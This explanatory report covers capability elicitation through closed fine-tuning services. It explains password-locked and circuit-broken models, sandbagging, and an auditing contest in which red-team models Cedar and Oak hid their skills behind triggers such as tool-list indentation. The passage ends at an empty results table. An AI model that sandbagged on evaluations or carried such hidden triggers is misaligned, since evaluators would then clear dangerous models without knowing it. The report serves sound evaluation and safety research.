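# Closed fine-tuning APIs and the recovery of suppressed model skills: the effect of hidden settings and low-rank adapters

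## Why would an evaluator fine-tune a model to find out what it can do?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and outside auditors run these tests before a release, and the developer may have to add safeguards if the model scores high. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have it and fail to show it. An evaluator who mistakes a hidden skill for a missing one may clear a dangerous model. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples, is one way to check for hidden skills.

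Fine-tuning a model to find out what it can do is a form of capability elicitation, which means prompting, training or otherwise working on a model to get the best performance it is capable of. If the elicitation is too weak, the evaluator reports a lower capability than the model has, which is called under-elicitation. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can fine-tune it as they please. But many developers keep the weights private, so an outside evaluator must use a closed fine-tuning API, a hosted service that trains a model on the user's data without releasing the weights or the training code. Fine-tuning through such a service can miss some of the model's capabilities.

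OpenAI fine-tuned its model gpt-oss for this purpose in 2025, before releasing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that fell below the "High" capability level of OpenAI's safety framework in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release the weights. The same scores after weak training would have been little evidence of what the model could not do.

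According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation, and its examples include fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, supports the concern about under-elicitation by referring to numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

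### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) supplies most of the vocabulary for this problem. In that paper, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if some prompt elicits it but that party does not know the prompt, so a skill can be hidden from an auditor even when the developer knows how to elicit it.

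An evaluator can therefore prove that a model possesses a skill with one good prompt, but can hardly prove that it lacks the skill, since an untried prompt might work. Fine-tuning is attractive because it replaces the search for a working prompt with a more systematic procedure. However, improvement after fine-tuning does not strictly prove that the model already possessed the skill because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, their definition of possession excludes skills that no prompt elicits but a little training easily would.

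### Three reasons for a low score

A low score can have three explanations: a suppressed skill, a poor prompt, or an absent skill.

A suppressed skill is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting, whatever the cause. The cause that worries evaluators most is sandbagging, or strategic underperformance on an evaluation. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) separates sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. It also distinguishes sandbagging that a developer induces from sandbagging that arises from the model's own learned objectives. Suppression can also be accidental. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions shallow "unlearning", in which a developer tries to delete a dangerous skill but only hides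 it, and training that stops a model from openly refusing but leaves it quietly underperforming instead.

A model can score below its ability because the evaluator prompted it poorly. Models are sensitive to wording, format and what they infer about the user. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and others that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A better ordinary prompt would raise the score, but searching for one is unreliable, as Taylor and colleagues found in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a blue team had to identify those two. The blue team tried worked examples in the prompt and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses. One of the two sandbagging models improved less than some of the harmless models did, and the harmless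 models differed in which prompts helped them. The blue team never found a principled way to tell whether a gain was a sign of sandbagging.

If the skill is absent, no prompt will help, and someone would have to teach it.

A model can score low because it lacks a skill or because the evaluator prompted it badly, and an improvement after fine-tuning doesn't settle which was the case. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one if the evaluator compares only what the models do. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking which behaviours a model could practically produce before training, given a finite number of attempts. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation,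 and training that brings new behaviours within reach is creation. The same training method can do either. For instance, training on examples from a stronger model may give the weaker model something it would never have produced itself.

In the second phase of Taylor and colleagues' contest, the blue team could train the models. It trained each one on a single demonstration (a training example that pairs a task with a good answer) taken from a stronger model. This unlocked the sandbagging models on the tasks where the team applied it, but it also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. A harmless model gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and an ordinary reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The reference model gained the same 10 points on the reasoning tasks when the demonstration came from a programming test, which suggests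 that the training improved how the model answered and taught it little about the problems. In tic-tac-toe, however, one demonstration was enough to teach a model how to win. Most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves it had seen.

The amount of training needed can suggest whether fine-tuning is eliciting a skill the model already had or teaching a new one. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues propose that a pretrained model may already contain several ways of responding to a question, so one example can be enough to single out the right one. They also warn that early progress may come from learning the answer format, which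 is quick and is little evidence of the skill itself.

Evaluators therefore face a trade-off, because more training makes success more likely but leaves more doubt about where the skill came from. The blue team restricted itself to one demonstration so that success would be easier to interpret. How much the doubt matters depends on the purpose of the test. An investigator who suspects sandbagging needs to know whether the model already had the skill. An evaluator who wants to know what a malicious user could achieve cares mainly about the resources required. The distinction is still somewhat useful there because, as Donoway and colleagues argue, people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent skill, while an absent one presents a higher barrier.

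### What happens during fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. In supervised fine-tuning, the user supplies demonstrations, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the model gives the demonstrated answers a higher probability. The software measures the model's error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 4.6 if the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The software works out which direction of change in each trainable weight would reduce the loss, then takes an optimizer step, which moves all of these weights slightly in those directions.

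The learning rate controls the size of the move. If it is too low, the weights have barely changed by the end of training. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and may damage abilities that the model had before. The batch size is the number of examples that the software processes before each step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole set of examples. Together they fix the number of steps:

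steps = epochs × (examples ÷ batch size)

Take 64 demonstrations and three epochs. With a batch size of 8 the software makes 3 × (64 ÷ 8) = 24 steps. With a batch size of 32 it makes 6. Two evaluators could both report "three epochs on 64 demonstrations" when one of them had updated the weights four times as often as the other. With a single demonstration, as in the contest above, every epoch is exactly one step, and the blue team trained for many epochs and kept the version that scored best. (Picking the best of many versions also flatters the measured gain somewhat.)

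Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no demonstrations. The model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The grading can be simple. Greenblatt and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The method is useful when the evaluator can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. But the model must sometimes succeed by itself, or there is nothing to reward.

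A formula that Li and Liu discuss shows how much the result of reinforcement training depends on how often the model was already right. Such training commonly includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2. A model that was right once in a hundred attempts would then be right about 60% of the time, while a model that was right once in a million attempts would still be right less than 0.02% of the time. In practice the second model would do even worse, because a training run that samples a few thousand answers would probably never produce a correct one.

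Both methods can operate on all of the model or on a small part of it. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds the product of two small trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A description of a fine-tuning experiment should include which of the two was used, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs, because the same data can produce different results under different settings.

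### Measuring recovery, and reading a failure

To compare elicitation methods, researchers need a measure of how much of a suppressed skill each one brings back. The recovery fraction is the gain from training divided by the gap between suppressed and unsuppressed performance:

recovery fraction = (score after training − suppressed score) ÷ (unsuppressed score − suppressed score)

Suppose a model scores 25% when its skill is suppressed and 75% when it is not, and fine-tuning raises the suppressed model's score to 65%. The recovery fraction is the 40-point gain divided by the 50-point gap, or 0.8. A fraction of 0 means training left the score unchanged, and 1 means it closed the gap.

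Calculating the recovery fraction requires the unsuppressed score, which an evaluator of a real model does not have. Researchers get it by building the suppression themselves, usually by training a password-locked model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Other studies use a different upper reference point. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, measures the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, so its percentages are not directly comparable with recovery fractions from locked models.

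A recovery fraction above 1 is a sign that training did more than undo the suppression. Oak, one of the two sandbagging models in the contest, underperformed only on a set of capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The password raised its score on those tasks by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery fraction of roughly 2.7. Some of the excess may be newly taught skill, and some may be ability the model did not show even with the password. The score does not distinguish between the two, and an evaluator without the password could easily have overestimated how much Oak was holding back.

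Oak also shows why a failed attempt to elicit a skill is harder to interpret than a successful one. A success shows that the skill can be reached with that amount of training, but a failure is evidence that the skill is missing only if the training was strong enough to reveal it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a model may never produce a good answer during reinforcement learning, and that supervised training may fail to generalise from its demonstrations or may need more of them than the evaluator has. The blue team did not have time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, such as the hacking challenges. It trained Oak on reasoning and programming demonstrations instead, saw no improvement on the hacking tasks, and classified the model as harmless. The 35-point gain came after the contest, when the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration of the right task.

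An evaluator who controls the training and doubts that a model's failure shows a lack of skill can try again with different demonstrations, a higher learning rate or more epochs. An evaluator using a closed fine-tuning API can make only the changes that the service permits.

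## What do closed fine-tuning services let the user set, and what do they hide?

OpenAI sells fine-tuning of its closed models through its API, and Microsoft sells fine-tuning of many of the same models through Foundry, the AI platform of its Azure cloud. Google and Amazon also run tuning services, whose settings may differ. On both OpenAI's and Microsoft's services, the user uploads a file of examples, picks a model and a training method, can change a few settings, and starts a job that runs for minutes or hours. When the job ends, the user gets the name of a new model to send prompts to.

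### Settings for each training method

*Methods*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, lists three settings that users can choose for supervised fine-tuning: the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, which scales a base learning rate that the service chooses. Each setting accepts a number or "auto", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. The page gives no minimum or maximum, so a user who wants to try extreme values may have to find the limits by submitting jobs.

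In *Fine-tuning best practices*, OpenAI advises customers to leave all three settings on automatic at first, which lets the service choose values based on dataset size. If the model then follows the examples less closely than expected, OpenAI suggests adding one or two epochs. If the answers become too uniform, it suggests removing one or two. If training does not seem to converge, it suggests a higher multiplier. This advice is for companies adapting a model to a product. An evaluator who counts correct answers has little reason to avoid uniform answers, and may need far more than one or two extra epochs to recover a deliberately suppressed skill.

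The automatic values are visible once the job has finished. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* shows the record of a sample job whose settings were left blank, which lists ten epochs, a batch size of 1 and a learning-rate multiplier of 1. With a file of ten demonstrations, those values give 10 × (10 ÷ 1) = 100 optimizer steps. The user can therefore repeat the job or change one value at a time. But the user can learn little about the size of each step from the multiplier without knowing the base learning rate, which the record does not include.

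Microsoft offers the same three settings and explains them in more detail in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The largest batch size is 256, and the automatic value is 0.2% of the number of training examples, so 10,000 examples would get a batch size of 20. With fewer than 500 examples, the formula gives a value below 1, which presumably becomes 1. Training on 64 demonstrations for three epochs would then take 192 steps, compared with 24 at a batch size of 8.

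Microsoft also defines its multiplier, which scales the learning rate used in pre-training, the model's original training on a very large body of text. It recommends trying values between 0.02 and 0.2 but does not give the pre-training rate. OpenAI's sample job uses a multiplier of 1, five times the top of that range, for GPT-4.1 nano, a model that Microsoft also tunes. The two services may use different base rates, or either Microsoft's range or OpenAI's sample value may be a poor guide to good practice. In either case, a multiplier that works for an evaluator on one service may not work on the other.

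Both companies also offer direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It has the same three settings plus beta, which sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the original model, much like β in the formula for reinforcement training. An evaluator trying to undo a suppression would probably want a low beta, since the original model underperforms.

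Reinforcement fine-tuning has seven settings on OpenAI's service. Besides the usual three, the user can set:

- a compute multiplier, which scales the amount of computation that the service spends exploring possible answers
- the reasoning effort, which can be low, medium or high
- the evaluation interval, which is the number of training steps between evaluation runs
- the number of evaluation samples.

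The evaluation interval and the number of samples affect how closely the user can follow training, but not how the weights change. In 2025, Microsoft allowed compute multipliers from 0.5 to 3, intervals from 1 to 25 steps, and 1 to 10 samples.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the user also supplies the grader. The grader can compare an answer with a reference text, run a Python script on it, have another model score it, or combine several such scores in a formula. This gives an evaluator considerable control over what the training rewards. However, OpenAI states in *Reinforcement fine-tuning* that the method cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task. Microsoft also pauses a reinforcement job once training and grading have cost $5,000, though the customer can resume it.

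| Service and method | Closed models that users can tune | Settings | Adapter or full weights | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supervised | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, probably also GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | Not stated | June to November 2026 |
| OpenAI, DPO | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | The same three, beta | Not stated | June 2025 to November 2026 |
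| OpenAI, reinforcement | None after the shutdown of o4-mini, scheduled for 23 October 2026 | The same three, compute multiplier, reasoning effort, evaluation interval, evaluation samples | Not stated | June to November 2026 |
| Microsoft, supervised | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | Low-rank adapter | May 2026 |
| Microsoft, DPO | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | The same three, beta | Probably a low-rank adapter | May 2026 |
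| Microsoft, reinforcement | o4-mini, and GPT-5 by invitation | The same three, compute multiplier, evaluation interval, evaluation samples | Probably a low-rank adapter | June 2026 for models, July 2025 for settings |

### Examples, checkpoints and metrics

OpenAI's and Microsoft's services both require at least ten training examples. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft considers ten too few to noticeably change a model's responses and recommends hundreds or thousands. These figures come from experience with ordinary customisation. Suppressed skills may need far fewer examples, since the blue team in Taylor and colleagues' contest unlocked models with one demonstration. To imitate that test on a closed service, an evaluator would have to submit ten copies of the demonstration, if the service accepts duplicates.

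OpenAI also tells customers that if 50 good examples have no effect, they should rethink the task or the prompt before adding more. This advice is sensible for a company with a limited budget, but an evaluator who followed it might give up too early on a well-hidden skill.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service cuts off any training example after 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If an evaluator trains a model on records of long hacking attempts, the missing text may include the part where the attempt succeeds. The same models accept up to 128,000 tokens when they answer prompts, so an evaluator can test them on longer tasks than the service will train them on.

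OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, at the end of each epoch but keeps only the last three. Microsoft also keeps three. The blue team trained for many epochs and selected the best version. A customer who trained for 20 epochs could choose only from the versions saved after epochs 18, 19 and 20, even if the best version came at epoch 6.

Users can partly get around this limit because both services let them start a new job from a model that an earlier job produced. An evaluator could run a chain of three-epoch jobs and keep every checkpoint. But the result may differ from that of one long job, because each new job may restart the learning-rate schedule and may discard the running averages that many optimizers keep from earlier steps.

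During training, users can follow the loss and the token accuracy, which is the share of tokens in the demonstrated answers that the model predicts correctly. If they upload a validation file, the service also computes both on those examples, which the model does not train on. An option in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lets users send the metrics to Weights & Biases, an outside tool for tracking training runs.

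Neither loss nor token accuracy measures whether the model can do the task. A model can predict most words of a demonstrated solution and still fail to solve a new problem, so the evaluator has to run the real test on each checkpoint. The metrics are more useful for interpreting a failure. If the training loss hardly fell, the fine-tuning was too weak to change the model much, and a low test score is almost no evidence that the skill is missing. If the loss fell a long way but the test score did not move, the model learned the demonstrations without generalising from them. This is stronger evidence that the skill is missing, but it isn't proof.

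### Choices that the user cannot see

A person who writes their own training code has to make many decisions that OpenAI and Microsoft make for their customers. Neither company's fine-tuning request has a field for any of the following:

- the base learning rate, which the multiplier scales
- the learning-rate schedule, meaning how the rate rises and falls over the course of a job
- the optimizer, the rule that turns the calculated directions of change into actual changes in the weights
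- the rank of the adapter, if there is one, which is the inner dimension of its two matrices and limits how complex its change to the weights can be
- the scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's contribution to the model
- the layers of the model that receive an adapter
- regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training examples.

The user also can't write a new loss function. In supervised training, the closest option is to exclude chosen messages in an example conversation from the loss. The service hides the weights and the model's internal activity, so an evaluator can't check after the job which parts of the model changed, or by how much.

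An evaluator who doesn't know the base learning rate can run several jobs with multipliers spread over a wide range, say 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and keep the best result. If the service accepts those values, one of the jobs will probably use a reasonable rate. The evaluator can't compensate in the same way for a rank that is too low or an adapter on the wrong layers, because more epochs and a higher multiplier train the same weights for longer and in larger steps without adding new ones.

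The hidden choices also make experiments harder to reproduce. Microsoft lets the user fix a seed, a number that controls the randomness in a job, and expects the same seed and settings to give the same result except in rare cases. But a company could change its optimizer or its default rank without changing anything the user sees. If two auditors used identical settings six months apart and got different results, they couldn't tell whether the service had changed.

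### Do the services train adapters or full weights?

Microsoft states that it uses LoRA to fine-tune models. It loosely describes the method as approximating the original weight matrix with one of lower rank, when LoRA actually adds a low-rank change to that matrix. Microsoft also says the method does not significantly affect performance, but gives no measurements with the claim. The explanation refers to the supervised phase of training, and the guide it appears in leaves the details of DPO and reinforcement training to other pages, so it is firm evidence that Azure uses LoRA for supervised fine-tuning but weaker evidence that it does so for the other two methods.

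OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent statement. OpenAI writes that it uses the customer's examples "to update the model's weights" and that it creates a "full model checkpoint" after each epoch. These phrases could describe either full fine-tuning or an adapter. The product of an adapter's two matrices has the same shape as the weight matrix it modifies, so a company can add that product to the weight matrix and get a complete model with updated weights.

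There are reasons to suspect that OpenAI uses adapters too. Microsoft tunes the same models, and the request format in its *Create a fine-tuning job* matches OpenAI's almost field for field, down to the wording of the descriptions. Both services require at least ten examples and keep three checkpoints. Adapters also save money because a company can keep one copy of the base model in memory and combine it with many customers' small adapters, whereas full fine-tuning produces a separate large model for every job.

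However, two companies can offer the same request format but run different training code. The difference between OpenAI's sample multiplier and Microsoft's recommended range is a small sign that these two may do so. OpenAI could also use adapters for some models or methods and full fine-tuning for others. OpenAI's service probably uses adapters, but an evaluator should report the training type as unknown.

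### Screening of training data and trained models

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may also be unable to use the most relevant training data. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI requires the training and test files to pass an automated safety screening. The screening runs when the user starts a job and takes 20 minutes in a sample timeline from OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API*.

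OpenAI also tests each new model after training. The June 2026 version of its *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm instructions and "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. If the model's failures in a category exceed the threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the user which categories were responsible. Microsoft also runs safety evaluations, for instance before it lets a customer deploy a checkpoint from a paused job.

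None of OpenAI's 13 categories names biology or hacking, so it is hard to predict how often an evaluator's job would fail. But demonstrations of how to break into a computer or grow a pathogen could easily count as illicit advice. The assessment after training may be the greater obstacle, because a job can fail it for producing the model the evaluator wanted. If fine-tuning made a model willing to give good answers about weapons, the evaluator might receive only a notice that the model had failed the "illicit" category. The notice would suggest that the model now complies with harmful requests, but the evaluator might have no way to measure how good its answers were.

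Training on harmless tasks similar to the dangerous ones, the obvious response to screening, failed to reveal Oak's hidden hacking skill. A developer could excuse a trusted evaluator from the screening, but the evaluator would have to negotiate an exemption separately.

### Which models can outsiders still tune?

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. After that, customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI shuts down the base models.

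Only eight days later, on 14 January 2027, OpenAI will remove most of those models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) from its API, along with their fine-tuned versions. An evaluator who trains one of them in December 2026 will have a few weeks to finish testing it, and nobody will be able to repeat the experiment on OpenAI's service afterwards.

Reinforcement fine-tuning appears to have ended. OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, together with their fine-tuned versions, for shutdown on 23 October. In December 2026, an established customer can still run supervised jobs and DPO on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini probably remain open too, because OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning gives length limits for training them.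 An evaluation group that had never used the platform before May can't train anything there.

Azure offered a wider choice of models in mid-2026. Besides the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, customers could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini and, if Microsoft invited them, on GPT-5. They could also fine-tune several open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, though an evaluator can download those and train them elsewhere. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply to its own API, so they don't show how long Microsoft will keep the same models.

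All of these models are well behind the frontier. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, 19 months after GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The latest fine-tuning addition in the changelog is DPO for the GPT-4.1 models, introduced in June 2025, and the lists of tunable models include nothing from the GPT-6 family.

This limits what closed fine-tuning can contribute to a safety assessment. The newest models are the most likely to have dangerous skills, and an outside evaluator can't fine-tune OpenAI's newest models through either service. A failure to find a hidden skill in GPT-4.1 is hardly evidence about GPT-6.2. To fine-tune a frontier model, an outsider would need a private agreement with the developer. That agreement might or might not give more control over the training than the public service did.

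OpenAI gives approved users access to some models it has specialised itself. One is GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it trained for security work such as reproducing software vulnerabilities and testing a client's defences. An evaluator with access could learn something about what further training brings out in a model. But OpenAI would have chosen the data and settings, and the evaluator could not try again with stronger training.

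### Hosted services that expose more

A hosted service can expose its training settings. When Microsoft introduced fine-tuning for Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, it offered it on "managed compute", where customers use their own allocation of processors. Microsoft said this option had more hyperparameters (settings of the training process) than its serverless service, in which Microsoft manages the hardware.

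Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, hosts open-weight models and exposes both the adapter's rank and the training loop, the repeated cycle of processing examples, calculating the loss and updating the weights. The provider still runs the hardware, but the user can control choices that OpenAI and Microsoft make inside their services.

The owner of a closed model could in principle offer much of the same control, since users don't need to see the weights to choose a rank or a learning-rate schedule. But the owner may have practical reasons not to. Adapters of a single standard size are probably easier to serve to many customers, and customers who want a chatbot with a particular tone have little use for the extra settings.

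An evaluator can use an open-weight model to measure how much rank, schedule or learning rate affects the recovery of a hidden skill. They can train it once with settings like those of a closed service and once with full control over the settings, then compare the results. But they will have to guess some of the service's settings, and the closed model may respond differently to the same training.

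## Can fine-tuning recover a suppressed skill when the evaluator controls the training?

Experiments on open-weight models show how much fine-tuning can recover when the evaluator chooses the method and every setting. Researchers lock a skill behind a password, then try to recover it through further training without the password. In good conditions, a single demonstration has been enough. Recovery was poorer when the demonstrations were weak or came from the wrong task. It sometimes failed completely when there were no demonstrations and the model never produced a good answer by itself.

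### Building and unlocking a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. They combine two policies, or ways of responding to prompts, in one model. The strong policy has the skill that the researchers want to hide, and the weak policy produces the poor answers that an unsuspecting evaluator would see. For programming problems, they built the model as follows:

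1. They fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek Coder with seven billion weights on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave them the strong policy.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong policy. The small model then made a proper attempt at each problem but did much worse. This was the weak policy.
3. They collected an answer from each policy to every problem in a training set.
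4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model on both sets of answers, and put the password in the prompt only where the answer came from the strong policy.

If x is a problem, the model therefore learned two rules:

x → weak answer to x

password + x + password → strong answer to x

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A model trained this way might learn to unlock for any odd sentence, so 80% of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about fluffy rugs or the opening moves of a chess game.

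To unlock the model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations without the password. They assumed that a real evaluator would not have answers from the strong policy, so they took the demonstrations from other sources, usually GPT-4 or an answer key. They used different problems for locking, unlocking and the final test so that a model could not score well by remembering answers. They used the locked model's score with the password as the ceiling.

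They used full fine-tuning for both locking and unlocking, so the results leave open how well a low-rank adapter would have done.

### Recovery on each task

The researchers tested four main tasks: writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining the bug in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from law to virology.

On code and mathematics, fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought the score close to the ceiling. One demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. A model that has learned both a weak and a strong policy apparently needs only a little fine-tuning to use the strong one by default.

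Recovering the suppressed skill on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, while a worked solution of several hundred words shows the model in detail what kind of answer the evaluator wants. A model can also memorise a few answer letters without changing how it answers other questions. A few multiple-choice demonstrations are therefore likely to give a weaker test than the same number of long answers.

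The demonstrations did not have to cover the whole subject. A model trained on 512 problems from one area of mathematics recovered just as well in the other areas. On MMLU, transfer between subjects was usually good but varied by subject, and it occurred even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues think that giving correct answers in general is a more prominent pattern inside the model than giving correct answers only in biology, so training on biology tends to bring back the general pattern.

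The critique task was the exception among the long-answer tasks. Training on the reference critiques improved the locked model quickly but left it well below the ceiling. The model's strong policy had gone through additional preference training, which made it better at critiques than a model that copied the references. When the researchers trained the locked model on the strong policy's critiques, its score came very close to the ceiling. The earlier gap therefore came from the reference critiques, which were a poor match for what the model could do, rather than from a lock that was harder to undo.

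Demonstrations from a weaker model had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level but often left them far below the ceiling. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. An evaluator in that position has no ceiling to compare the score with, and sees it rise and level off as it would after a successful elicitation.

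### Training without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tested several forms of reinforcement learning on tasks that an evaluator can grade but not demonstrate. In one, called expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. They ran 50 rounds.

If the locked model is right 1% of the time, about six of the 640 answers in a round are correct. All of them are selected, so they make up about a tenth of the 64 answers in the new training set. Because the model trains on a better mix of answers than it produced, it does better in the next round and gives the researchers more correct answers to select. If none of the 640 answers is correct, expert iteration breaks the ties at random and the model trains on 64 of its own mistakes. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of preference training (DPO), which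 compared two answers to each problem and used only the pairs with different scores, so it has no pairs to train on if every answer is wrong.

When the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is very bad and the locked model rarely found a good solution to learn from. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text without the password, reinforcement learning could not recover its skill.

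Weak demonstrations are useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning, though they limit the result when the evaluator relies on them alone. Reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps when it followed a short round of supervised training on answers of middling quality.

Expert iteration needs no special access to the training code. An evaluator can sample answers from a model, grade them independently, and submit the best ones as an ordinary supervised fine-tuning job. But on a closed service, 50 rounds would require 50 separate jobs.

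### Circuit-broken models

A password lock trains the model's answers, but its internal activity need not change much. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made the lock harder to break by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind an unwanted kind of answer.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how to build a lock of this kind. The researchers first train an ordinary password lock. They then train the model again so that, without the password, a group of middle layers pushes the internal representation (the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next) away from its earlier direction. The later layers then work from different information. Niyigaba and colleagues explain that this is assumed to make the model harder to unlock. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged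 Capabilities* (2026), which tests five kinds of sandbagging model, calls the circuit-broken kind "the robustness boundary".

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of unlocking their models. They put worked examples in the prompt, steered the model by altering its internal activity while it answered, trained it not to refuse requests, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. According to a summary by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered hidden skills, while steering failed on the circuit-broken models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes the comparison and reports that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective. Neither summary mentions whether the training used low-rank adapters, so the result supports fine-tuning in general but isn't evidence for training with or without them specifically.

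An evaluator on a closed service cannot steer the model, but loses little if steering is also the weaker method against robust locks.

### Recovery from one demonstration

Taylor and colleagues' contest was a harder test because the red team chose its locks to defeat the blue team. It was run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The red team made both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by password-locking Llama 3.3 70B with low-rank adapters. Without its password, Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on almost everything. The red team trained it to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weak model. Oak's password was the indentation in its list of available tools. On hacking tasks, Oak performed normally if the list used two-space indentation and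 badly if it used the usual four.

Before the blue team could train the models, it estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and wrote that Cedar was the only model it would deploy. Training on a single demonstration raised the estimate to 96%. For each model, the team adjusted the learning rate by hand until the model learned the demonstration about halfway through the run. Taylor and colleagues do not say whether this training used adapters.

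The table shows scores for the two sandbagging models before and after training on one demonstration of the task being tested. The last column shows the effect of the same kind of training on an ordinary, unlocked copy of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model and task | Without password | With password | After one demonstration | Unlocked Llama 3.3 70B after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
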